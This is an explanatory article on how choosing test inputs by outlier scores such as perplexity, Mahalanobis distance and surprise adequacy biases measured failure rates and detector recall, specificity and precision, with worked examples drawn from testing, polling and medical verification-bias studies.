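# Choosing test inputs by outlier score: how it biases results and how random reference samples correct them

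## What outlier scores measure and why evaluators select with them

Evaluators test an AI system by running it on inputs and checking the outputs. Inputs are often plentiful. A company may hold millions of logged user requests, and a language model can write thousands of red-team prompts (prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour) in an afternoon. Checking takes more work because somebody has to decide whether each output is right, so evaluators label only some of the inputs. One way to choose which is to give every input an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is compared with some body of data, and label the inputs that score highest. The full set of inputs is the pool, and the labelled high scorers are the selected subset.

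### A large pool and a small budget

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, set the problem out formally. A pool holds $N$ inputs without labels, the evaluator can afford $M$ labels, and $M$ is much smaller than $N$. The quantity of interest is the average loss over the whole pool. If the loss is 1 for a failure (an output that the evaluation counts as wrong) and 0 otherwise, that average is the failure rate:

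$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if input $i$ produces a failure. Their pools ranged from 198 graduate-level science questions to 12,032 questions across many subjects, and one of their main comparisons allowed 70 labels.

Budgets are this small partly because grading takes experts and partly because developers repeat evaluations with every new version of a model. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that looks for security holes in code, where only a security analyst may be able to tell whether the model was right. They report their main results for 200 labels. Choosing the inputs also takes compute, though less than it used to. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a model smaller than the one under test can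 guide the choice well.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers may want to find as many failures as their budget allows, so that developers can study and fix them, or to estimate how often the system fails. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, defines both aims exactly. For fault detection, the best subset of a given size is the one on which the model performs worst. For performance estimation, it is the one on which measured performance is closest to performance on the whole pool. If the pool has enough failures, an ideal fault-detection subset contains only failures, so its failure rate is 100% regardless of the pool's.

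Software engineers made the same distinction, between debug testing and operational testing, long before neural networks. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) point out that operational testing frustrates people who want to improve an accurate system, because a representative sample consists almost entirely of successes.

Measurements on language models show how different estimating a failure rate is from finding the prompts that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 safety prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough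 to estimate the rate but far too few to list the prompts that can fail.

A selection method can likewise help estimate accuracy without helping find failures, or the reverse. One task that Asgari and colleagues studied was spotting code that its developers had admitted needs repair. A design that spread 200 labels over the whole range of a score estimated accuracy with a typical error of 2.1 percentage points, against 3.4 for a simple random sample. It found about 80 failures, no more than the random sample. A design that moved its labels towards failure-rich regions found about 126 failures, but its typical error was 4.0 points.

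Evaluators select inputs by outlier score to find failures. They expect a system that learned from examples to be weakest where it had the fewest, and they can compute how unusual an input is without any labels. The labels they then collect for the selected inputs generally do not give the system's failure rate.

### How to compute an outlier score

To compute most outlier scores, an evaluator first turns an input $x$ into a vector $z(x)$. For text, this vector is often an embedding, which a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The vector can also consist of activations from inside the network under test. The evaluator then chooses fitting data, the inputs that define what counts as usual.

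The simplest score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours in the fitting data:

$$s_{\text{near}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z(x)-z(x_{(j)})\rVert,$$

where $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ are the fitting inputs closest to $x$. A prompt scores high if even its nearest relatives are far away.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual neighbours with a summary of the whole cloud, its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Testers usually compute the squared form:

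$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = (z(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu).$$

The inverse matrix rescales each direction by its normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. A deviation of 10 adds $10^2/100 = 1$ to the score in the first coordinate and $10^2/1 = 100$ in the second. Classifiers usually have one mean per class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that negates the distance to the nearest class mean, so a high value means an ordinary input. Because the sign varies between versions, it is worth checking before sorting a pool with borrowed code.

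The third approach estimates a probability density $\hat f$ from the fitting data and takes $-\log \hat f(z(x))$, which rises as the density falls. For text, a language model already supplies probabilities, and the usual score is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words or word pieces of the prompt and $p$ is the probability that the model gives each one after those before it. If every piece had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The division by $T$ matters, because without it long prompts would score high merely for being long. Random characters have a high perplexity. A politely worded request for a poison recipe may have a very low one, since nothing in the formula concerns harm.

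### Surprise adequacy

Software testers often use a family of scores called surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). An input's activation trace is the vector of values that a network's neurons produce when given that input. Surprise adequacy compares the trace of a new input with the traces of the training data, and "surprise" refers only to the difference between these activations.

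The likelihood-based version, LSA, is a negative log density. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each training trace, averages the bumps into a density $\hat f$, and takes

$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x).$$

Kim and colleagues compute this for a single layer and drop neurons whose values hardly vary, because the calculation fails when it includes every neuron. For classifiers, they use only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$, since a scrawled digit may be ordinary among all handwritten digits but very odd for a 7.

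The distance-based version, DSA, uses two distances. First find $x_a$, the training input whose trace lies nearest to that of $x$ among those with the same predicted class. Call the distance between these traces $\text{dist}_a$. Then, starting from $x_a$, find the nearest training trace of any other class, and call that distance $\text{dist}_b$. The score is

$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}.$$

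With a gap of 4 between the classes, an input at distance 2 from its own class scores 0.5 and one at distance 6 scores 1.5. Asgari and colleagues measure the second distance from the new input itself, so two studies of "DSA" may rank the same pool differently. The numerator alone is a plain nearest-neighbour distance. Because of the denominator, DSA reflects both how unusual an input is and where it lies relative to the boundary between classes, where classifiers tend to make mistakes. DSA has no obvious use for tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle.

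### Every score is relative to its fitting data

No input is an outlier on its own. *You've Changed* (2025) reports the average GPT-2 perplexity of texts written by several other language models. It was about 24 for texts by the small model text-ada-001 and about 5.8 for texts by a later OpenAI model. An evaluator who pooled prompts from both and ranked them by GPT-2 perplexity would mostly be selecting prompts by which model wrote them.

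The choice of representation matters as much. Kim and colleagues tested whether LSA separates ordinary digit images from adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. They measured this with AUC, here the chance that a random adversarial image scores above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For one kind of attack, three layers of the network gave an AUC of about 0.99. The last hidden layer gave 0.38, so the altered images mostly looked *less* unusual than the ordinary ones. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found that even with the layer fixed, retraining the same network from a different random start can change the scores considerably.

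A version of this problem also arises with text. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) compares several distances for choosing test inputs, and their success at finding failures varied widely between tasks. In one task, the inputs were strings of brackets, which have little meaning for embeddings to capture, and a different kind of distance did better.

### Unusual does not mean failing

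In experiments on two image collections, Kim and colleagues found lower accuracy on the images with high LSA. But they also warned that an input can be too surprising to be relevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) found that misclassification correlated only weakly with surprise adequacy and clearly more strongly with simple measures of the model's uncertainty.

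A much larger comparison had a different result for at least one of the two scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested 15 selection methods with budgets that averaged 125 labels. Across 22 classification settings, the inputs with the highest DSA included 105 misclassifications on average, compared with about 16 for random selection. On film reviews, with four different models, selecting by LSA found between 7 and 12 failures, while random selection found between 18 and 25. When the researchers replaced half of the reviews with corrupted text, selecting by LSA found 72 failures and random selection found 35. When they used deliberately misleading text instead, LSA selection found 8 and random selection found 39. Selecting by LSA therefore found more failures than random selection in one pool and fewer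 in the others, even though the last two comparisons used the same model.

How well a score finds failures also depends on the system under test. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by length, a crude label-free score, to look for failures that had not appeared in five responses. Among the longest tenth of prompts, such failures were 1.64 times as common as in a random selection for the model Gemma 3n E4B, but 0.82 times as common for Qwen. Ranking by similarity to prompts that had already failed worked better for both models, but that ranking uses outcomes, so it isn't an outlier score.

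The opposite error also occurs when an input from a quite different distribution gets an ordinary score. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because telling the training classes apart had never required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. They also note that an outlier can come from the same distribution as the training data, since every distribution has rare members.

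### Taking the top k or drawing at random

Which inputs get labeled depends on both the outlier score and the strategy for selecting inputs based on it. Asgari and colleagues treat these as separate choices, and the selection strategy has the larger effect on what conclusions the labels can support.

Taking the top $k$ means sorting the pool and labelling the $k$ highest scorers. Chance plays no part. Each input's inclusion probability, the chance that the design gives it of receiving a label, is 1 above the cut and 0 below it. Simple random sampling ignores the score and gives every input the same chance. Between them lies sampling in proportion to the score, where each draw picks input $i$ with probability

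$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}.$$

Suppose that the scores in a pool of 10,000 inputs add up to 20,000, and that the evaluator makes 500 draws with probability proportional to score, putting each input back after drawing it. An input with a score of 8 has a chance of $1-(1-0.0004)^{500}$, about 18%, of being drawn at least once. An input with a score of 2 has a chance of about 5%. The sample still leans towards unusual inputs, but every input with a positive score can enter it and the evaluator knows each one's chance, which makes a later correction possible. Scores must not be negative for this method to work. Perplexity is always positive, but a negative log density can be negative, in which case it needs rescaling first.

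### Testing the system and testing its detector

Evaluators also use the same labels to measure the accuracy of detectors. Many teams use a classifier, a monitor or another language model acting as judge to flag suspected failures in a system's outputs. A detector's recall is the share of true failures that it flags, its specificity is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures. To check the automated judge behind their counts, one of Broadwater and Broadwater scored 200 responses by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Against those scores, the judge had a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 76.0%. These figures measure the judge's accuracy, whereas the 7.5% rate of unsafe responses is the share of Qwen's responses that the judge labeled unsafe.

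A hypothetical example shows both kinds of measurement. A team records one response from the model under test to each of 10,000 red-team prompts. It computes an outlier score for every prompt, and reviewers label the responses to the 500 highest-scoring prompts without error. The team also runs a detector on all 10,000.

| Prompts | Failures | Failures flagged | Non-failures | Non-failures flagged |
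|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 selected | 100 | 90 | 400 | 80 |
| 9,500 not selected | 190 | 57 | 9,310 | 93 |
| Whole pool of 10,000 | 290 | 147 | 9,710 | 173 |

The failure rate is 20% among the selected prompts, 2% among the others and 2.9% in the pool. The selection clearly succeeds at finding failures. The team has found 100, about a third of those in the pool, while 500 prompts drawn at random would contain 14 or 15 on average. But the team sees only the first row of the table, plus the detector's 150 unlabelled flags among the other 9,500 prompts. It does not know that 57 of those flags are correct, or that the detector has missed another 133 failures.

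## How selection shifts the measured failure rate

In the example, 20% of the selected prompts fail, compared with 2.9% of the whole pool, so the selected prompts fail almost seven times as often. The size and direction of this gap depend on how failure and selection vary together across the pool.

### The covariance identity

Let $r_i$ be 1 if the evaluator selects input $i$ and 0 otherwise, just as $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator selects $n$ of the $N$ inputs, a share $f = n/N$. The failure rate in the selected subset is then

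$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i y_i = \frac{1}{f}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i y_i .$$

The average on the right is the share of the pool that the evaluator selects and that also fails. If selection had nothing to do with failing, this share would equal $f\theta$. The covariance measures how far the actual share departs from that:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i y_i - f\theta .$$

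Dividing by $f$ gives the identity:

$$\theta_S - \theta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,y)}{f} .$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any score and any system, whatever makes the inputs fail. In the example, the 100 selected failures make up 0.01 of the pool. If selection and failure were uncorrelated, that share would be 0.05 × 0.029 = 0.00145. The covariance is the difference, 0.00855. Dividing it by the selected fraction, 0.05, gives 0.171, which is the gap between the 20% failure rate among selected inputs and the 2.9% rate in the whole pool.

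A second form is often easier to reason with. The pool's failure rate is a weighted average of the rate among selected inputs and the rate among the others, $\theta_U$, so

$$\theta_S - \theta = (1-f)(\theta_S - \theta_U).$$

With the example's figures, this is 0.95 × (0.20 − 0.02), again 0.171. The evaluator knows $f$ and $\theta_S$ but has no labels for computing $\theta_U$.

Survey statisticians use a third form, because people who answer a poll also differ from people who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, split the error into three factors:

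$$\theta_S - \theta = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_y .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being selected and failing, and $\sigma_y=\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example the factors are about 0.234, 4.36 and 0.168. The middle factor depends only on the share of the pool selected and grows quickly as that share shrinks. For 500 labels from a pool of a million it would be about 45, so even a weak correlation could produce a large error.

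### When outliers fail more, and when they fail less

The covariance is positive if failures are concentrated among high-scoring inputs. Evaluators hope for this when they select by outlier score, but it makes the system look worse than it is. In the example, a team that treated the subset's result as the system's performance would report a success rate of 80% instead of the true 97.1%.

It can also be negative. Many of the strangest prompts in a red-team pool may be strings of broken characters, to which the model replies that it does not understand. Others may be manipulation attempts so clumsy that the model refuses them. The requests that get a harmful answer may be short, fluent and ordinary. Suppose only 5 of the 500 selected prompts fail, while the other 9,500 contain 190 failures.

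| | Outliers fail more | Outliers fail less |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 500 selected | 100 | 5 |
| Failures in the pool of 10,000 | 290 | 195 |
| Covariance | 0.00855 | −0.000475 |
| Measured success rate | 80% | 99% |
| True success rate | 97.1% | 98.05% |

In the second case the system looks better than it is, because the measured failure rate is 1%, about half the true rate of 1.95%. The difference is only 0.95 percentage points, compared with 17.1 in the first case. A measured rate cannot fall below zero, so an error in this direction can never exceed the true failure rate and is always small in percentage points when failures are rare. For a safety evaluation, the ratio between the two rates usually matters more, since a developer who expects ten harmful answers a day and gets twenty has made a serious mistake.

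Whether selection raises or lowers the measured failure rate also depends on what the evaluation counts as a failure. The same garbled prompts, with the same outlier scores, lower the rate if a useless but harmless reply counts as a success, and raise it if the evaluation measures helpfulness and counts that reply as a failure.

### Why the selected labels cannot reveal the bias

In the original example, the team labels 500 prompts and finds that 100 of them fail, a rate of 20%. The pool's failure rate could still be much lower or higher. If 2% of the other prompts fail, the subset overstates the pool's rate by 17.1 points. If 20% of them fail, there is no bias. If 40% fail, the pool's rate is 39% and the subset understates it by 19 points. From the labels alone, the team can conclude only that the pool contains at least 100 failures and at least 400 non-failures, so its failure rate is between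 1% and 96%.

A confidence interval does not correct this bias, because the usual formula accounts only for chance differences between random samples, and the top 500 inputs by outlier score are not a random sample. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%, far from the true rate of 2.9%.

The team might instead look for a trend inside the subset. If failures become less common from the highest-scoring prompts to the 500th, inferring that they are rarer still among the rest requires assuming that the same pattern continues through the 95% of the pool with no labels. Even if one kind of failure, such as failures on prompts in a rare language, gets high scores, another kind, such as failures on polite requests for dangerous information, may get ordinary ones.

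Pollsters have the same difficulty, but an election eventually reveals the true result. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, was able to compute the correlation between answering a large US survey and voting for Donald Trump in 2024 only because the votes had been counted. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes the same point about surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official vaccination records as the true value. An evaluator who labels only outliers has no comparable source for the true failure rate.

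An evaluator could try using the correlation from an earlier evaluation in which every input was labelled. Chooi tried the equivalent for polls, correcting the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote share with the average correlation from 2016. This cut their typical error across states from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi attributes the improvement to the correlations being similar in both elections and warns that a later election might differ. There is less reason to expect a stable correlation for outlier scores, because the direction of the bias can change with the pool and with the model, as the comparative studies below show.

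### Why a larger selected subset does not remove the bias

With a random sample, more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Labeling further down a ranking instead adds the next most unusual inputs, which may also fail more or less often than the rest. Suppose the team in the example labels another 500 prompts and finds 50 failures. The measured failure rate is now 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, which is still 12.1 points too high. But the usual standard error, which describes only chance variation, has shrunk from 1.8 points to 1.1. Measured in standard errors, the bias has grown from 9.6 to 10.7. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this effect, in which collecting more data this way makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

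The bias disappears only if selected and unselected inputs fail equally often, or if the evaluator labels the whole pool. A very good outlier score can make the bias persist as more inputs are labeled. If all 290 failures were in the top half of the ranking, the team could label all 5,000 prompts in that half and still measure a failure rate of 5.8%, twice the true rate.

Zhang and colleagues ranked 25,000 film reviews by LSA, the likelihood-based surprise score, and used the top-ranked reviews to estimate how accurately a small Transformer judged whether a review was positive. The estimate was off by an average of 8.2 percentage points with 50 to 200 labels and 8.4 points with 500 to 1,000. With the same increase in labels, the average error of random samples fell from 4.1 points to 1.3.

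In the running example, the 500 selected labels estimate the failure rate about as accurately as one random label would. The subset's failure rate has a squared error of 0.171², or about 0.029, while an estimate from a single randomly chosen prompt has an expected squared error of 0.029 × 0.971, or about 0.028. In the variant with 5 selected failures, the absolute error is much smaller, so the selected labels are as accurate as roughly 210 random ones.

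Similar losses occur in polling even though the correlations there are tiny, averaging about −0.0044 across states in Chooi's data. The survey had nearly fifty times as many respondents in Texas as in Wyoming, but the 4,222 in Texas were only as informative as about 19 random ones, and the 88 in Wyoming as about 17.

### How the direction varies between pools and models

The identity does not determine the direction of the bias in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the broadest evidence, because they knew the true label of every input and could compare each selected subset with a random sample. They used four budgets (50, 100, 150 and 200 labels) and built shifted pools by replacing half of the original inputs or by changing the mix of classes. Dividing the average number of failures they found by the average budget of 125 gives the failure rate an evaluator would have measured. The table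 shows some results for LSA.

| Pool | Model | Failure rate, highest LSA | Failure rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Transformer | 7% | 14% |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | Transformer | 58% | 28% |
| Film reviews, half deliberately misleading | Transformer | 6% | 31% |
| Film reviews, 80% positive | Transformer | 27% | 23% |
| Film reviews, 80% negative | Transformer | 3% | 10% |
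| Android apps, half from another collection | DeepDrebin | 34% | 11% |
| Driving images | Dave2V2 | 58% | 31% |
| Driving images | Epoch | 14% | 22% |

The random figures are averages of three runs and still somewhat noisy, so the small difference for mostly positive reviews means little. The larger differences include both higher and lower failure rates than on random samples, even for the same Transformer. On the driving images, a failure is a steering angle that is wrong by more than a set threshold. Dave2V2 failed more often on its most surprising images than on random ones, while Epoch failed less often. Using the bias measured for one of these models to correct the other's estimate would have made that estimate worse.

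The results also depended on the kind of data. When the task was to spot malicious Android apps, selecting by LSA found more failures than random selection in six of seven settings and the same number in the seventh. LSA did poorly on the unaltered film reviews, possibly because reviews full of extreme praise or abuse produce unusual activations but are very easy to classify, while lukewarm reviews produce ordinary activations but are hard to classify. The study did not test this explanation.

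Across all 30 settings, performance estimates from LSA-selected subsets were off by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.9 for random samples. The distance-based score DSA found by far the most failures but also gave by far the worst estimates, with an average error of 73 points over the 22 classification settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend DSA for finding failures in classifiers, and random or deliberately diverse selection for estimating performance.

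The DSA figures are high enough to deserve some suspicion. On the original film reviews, the Transformer misclassified about 95% of the inputs that DSA selected. Because this task has only two possible answers, reversing the Transformer's answers on those inputs would make about 95% of them correct. It would be strange if a score computed without labels, from the model's own activations, could improve on the model's predictions by that much. Code that used each review's true class where the definition calls for the predicted class could produce such a result, but it would need the labels that selection is meant to save. Evaluators who want to rely on DSA should first check which class their own code uses.

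### Surprise scores against other predictors of failure

DSA did much worse in another recent comparison. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) studied 68 image classifiers given extra training on corrupted images, such as noisy or overly bright ones. They ranked corrupted test images with their own new method and ten existing ones, including LSA, DSA and a Mahalanobis version of surprise. They then counted the misclassified images in the top 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of each ranking. At the medium level of corruption, none of the three surprise scores was the best existing method in any of the 92 combinations of classifier and selection budget. A method that combines the classifier's uncertainty with disagreement among separately trained copies was best in 43.

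DSA did better than the other two surprise scores, which fits the idea that it is useful because it measures closeness to a class boundary. Unusualness also had some value. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that each component of the new method improved its predictions, including an out-of-distribution score. The two studies differ in their models, pools and DSA code, so it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. Given this conflict, a high ranking for DSA in one study is weak evidence of how it will perform on another pool.

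Older work helps explain why results depend so much on the pool. Ma and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no association, to measure how well scores rank misclassified images above correctly classified ones. On ordinary test images, the correlations for eight models ranged from 0.04 to 0.21 for LSA and from 0.09 to 0.32 for DSA. For the model's highest class probability, a simple measure of confidence, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.36, with lower confidence associated with more errors.

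Then they added adversarial images, and most of the correlations rose. For one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation for LSA rose from 0.20 to 0.46 after they added 1,000 images altered by a particular attack. The network misclassified all of the added images, so a score that only recognised altered images would have appeared to predict failure. A further test separated these two abilities by using only altered images, some classified correctly and some not. This was possible because the attack changes an image step by step, and the network still classifies most of the intermediate versions correctly. Among these images, the correlation for LSA was 0.21, about the same as on ordinary images.

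An outlier score can therefore do well in a benchmark by telling two sources of data apart, if one source contains most of the failures. It will keep doing well only while the pool has that composition. The same can happen with a red-team pool that mixes ordinary user requests with machine-written attacks. If most of the attacks work, selecting unusual prompts will overstate the failure rate. Once developers have trained the model to refuse those attacks, the same score with the same cut-off may understate it. Hu and colleagues excluded studies that only detect out-of-distribution inputs from their survey because a model may get such inputs right or wrong.

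### What is missing for language models

These comparisons are weak evidence about large language models. Ma et al. and Abbasishahkoo et al. tested only image classifiers. Zhang et al.'s text models each had fewer than 700,000 parameters and only classified reviews as positive or negative. None of the three studies measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, so none tested whether perplexity or the distance between prompt embeddings predicts compliance.

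Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by length, which helped for only one of their two language models. Their ranking is closer to the case of interest, but length is a crude measure of how unusual a prompt is. To test the effect of unusualness directly, evaluators would label several models' responses to every prompt in a large pool and report the failure rate at each level of the outlier score. Until evaluators have such results for pools like their own, they have no good basis for assuming that unusual prompts make a language model look either worse or better than it is.

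## How selection distorts the measured accuracy of a detector

On the 500 labelled prompts in the running example, the detector catches nine failures in ten. In the whole pool it catches about half.

| | Selected prompts | Other prompts | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 50.7% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 52.9% | 38% | 45.9% |

The team can compute only the first column.

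### Recall, specificity and precision in the running example

Measured recall is too high because nobody labels the inconspicuous failures. An outlier score and a detector may both respond to conspicuous features, such as text in a strange encoding, so the failures that enter the subset tend to be ones the detector can catch. The detector missed 133 of the other 190 failures, which came from ordinary-looking prompts, but measured recall omits these misses. The pool's recall is the average of 90% inside the subset and 30% outside it, weighted by the number of failures in each group.

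Selecting by outlier score makes measured specificity too low because it picks odd but harmless prompts, which trigger false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 80 of the 400 selected non-failures, a specificity of 80%, but only 93 of the other 9,310. A team that applied the 80% figure to the whole pool would expect about 1,940 false alarms, but there are 173.

Precision is only 7 points too high, but this small error is the result of large ones that nearly cancel. If $\pi$ is the share of failures, $R$ the recall and $S$ the specificity, then

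$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)(1-S)}.$$

The pool's values give a precision of 45.9%. Raising the share of failures from 2.9% to the subset's 20% increases precision to 87.7%, because there are more failures to find and fewer non-failures to flag by mistake. Raising recall to 90% increases it to 92.7%, and lowering specificity to 80% then reduces it to 52.9%. With slightly more false alarms, the subset's precision would have been lower than the pool's.

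Putting the pool's true failure rate, 2.9%, into this formula while keeping the subset's recall and specificity makes the precision estimate worse. It gives 11.8%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 52.9%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses the formula to predict precision when attacks become rarer, assuming that the detector's scores for attacks and its scores for harmless cases each keep the same distribution. That assumption does not hold when inputs are selected by outlier score.

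The direction of each error depends on which inputs the selection favours. For recall, compare the failures that the detector flags with those it misses. If selection takes a share $q_{\text{flagged}}$ of the former and $q_{\text{missed}}$ of the latter, the recall in the subset, $R_S$, satisfies

$$\frac{R_S}{1-R_S}=\frac{q_{\text{flagged}}}{q_{\text{missed}}}\cdot\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

In the example, the subset contains 61% of the flagged failures (90 of 147) and 7% of the missed ones (10 of 143), so recall rises. Specificity falls because the subset contains 46% of the false alarms but only 3% of the non-failures that the detector correctly did not flag. Precision, the proportion of flagged inputs that are failures, rises because the subset contains a larger share of the flagged failures (61%) than of the false alarms (46%).

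### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias and have studied it for decades. It arises when only some of the patients who take a diagnostic test also get the definitive examination for the disease, and those patients differ from the rest. For example, men usually get a prostate biopsy only if their blood test result exceeds a threshold, so doctors know little about how many cancers the test misses. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called "selective labels", as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

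*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a worked example. A test with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Doctors then give a definitive examination to everyone who tests positive and a tenth of those who test negative. They see all 80 cases the test caught but only 2 of the 20 it missed, so measured recall is 80 out of 82, or 98%. They also see all 90 false alarms but only 81 of the 810 healthy people who tested negative, so measured specificity is 47%. Measured recall rises and measured specificity falls whenever a positive result makes the definitive examination more likely, among both the ill and the healthy.

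Precision in this example is 47% with or without the selection, because who gets the examination depends only on the test result. Every positive patient has the same chance of getting it, whether ill or not. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that precision is biased too if other information about the patient influences the decision. They cite a study of a heart test in which doctors used both the test result and the patient's history to decide who got the definitive examination. An outlier score is also information beyond the test result, so an evaluator who selects by it cannot assume that the measured precision is correct.

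The distortion can be severe in real studies. Alonzo describes 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Doctors did the definitive examination on 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the examined patients, recall was 74.1% and specificity was 65.0%. A standard correction, which assumes that only the test result influenced who got the examination, changes these estimates to 24.0% and 94.4%. The problem persists in medical AI. Verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies of thyroid nodule diagnosis that *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* reviews, because usually only surgically removed nodules had a confirmed diagnosis.

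An evaluator can look for this distortion without more labels by checking whether the measured recall and specificity are consistent with the share of cases flagged. In the heart data, a test with a recall of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0% would be positive for at least 35% of patients, however many were ill. The ultrasound was positive for 80 of the 487, about 16%, so the two figures cannot both be right. The running example fails the same check, because a detector with 90% recall and 80% specificity would flag at least 20% of any pool, and this one flags 3.2%. The check does little to narrow down the true values, since the detector's recall could be anywhere from 1% to 96%, depending on how many of the unlabelled prompts failed.

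### How the share of failures changes precision and F1

Even if selection brought in more failures without favouring easy or hard ones, some measures would change. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this with 10,000 cases, half of them positive, and a model whose recall, specificity and precision were all 75%. When they kept every positive case and half of the negative ones, measured precision rose to 86%. When they did the reverse, it fell to 61%. Recall, specificity and AUC stayed the same, because recall is calculated only from positive cases, specificity only from negative ones, and AUC from pairs with one of each.

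The effect on precision is largest when failures are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of harmless interactions alone. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, 47.4% of the defence's interventions are correct. In a test set where 20% of interactions are attacks, its precision would be 99.6%.

Any measure that includes precision inherits this sensitivity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

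$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

and average precision is the mean of precision over all possible cut-offs, weighted by how much recall each adds. In the running example, F1 is 0.67 in the subset and 0.48 in the pool.

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) showed in *Anomaly Detection* how much these two measures can change while the detector stays nearly the same. They trained detectors only on normal records, which left the anomalies in the training portion of a dataset unused. Some researchers add these anomalies to the test set, which raises the proportion of anomalies there. Using a smaller portion of the normal records for testing raises it further. The table gives the results for a collection of thyroid records.

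| Share of anomalies in the test set | F1 | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.446 | 0.488 | 0.935 |
| About 11% | 0.647 | 0.719 | 0.931 |
| About 34% | 0.781 | 0.880 | 0.929 |

Part of the rise in F1 comes from a different way of setting the cut-off, but average precision, which uses no single cut-off, rose just as much. On a network traffic dataset, F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.94 while AUC stayed near 0.74. Fourure and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed cut-off, precision and F1 increase with the share of anomalies. They recommend reporting AUC instead. That solves the problem if only the proportion of failures changes, but AUC can still be biased when a score decides which failures and non-failures enter the test set.

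### Selecting by the detector's own score

Many detectors give each input a score and flag those that score above a cut-off chosen by the user. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off produces the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, studied how this curve changes when evaluators label only high-scoring cases, as a tax authority does when it audits the returns that a model scores as most likely to contain errors.

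Suppose an evaluator labels every input whose detector score $a$ exceeds $s$, and the detector flags those above a higher cut-off $c$. The measured recall and false-alarm rate are then

$$R_S=\frac{P(a>c\mid\text{failure})}{P(a>s\mid\text{failure})},\qquad 1-S_S=\frac{P(a>c\mid\text{non-failure})}{P(a>s\mid\text{non-failure})}.$$

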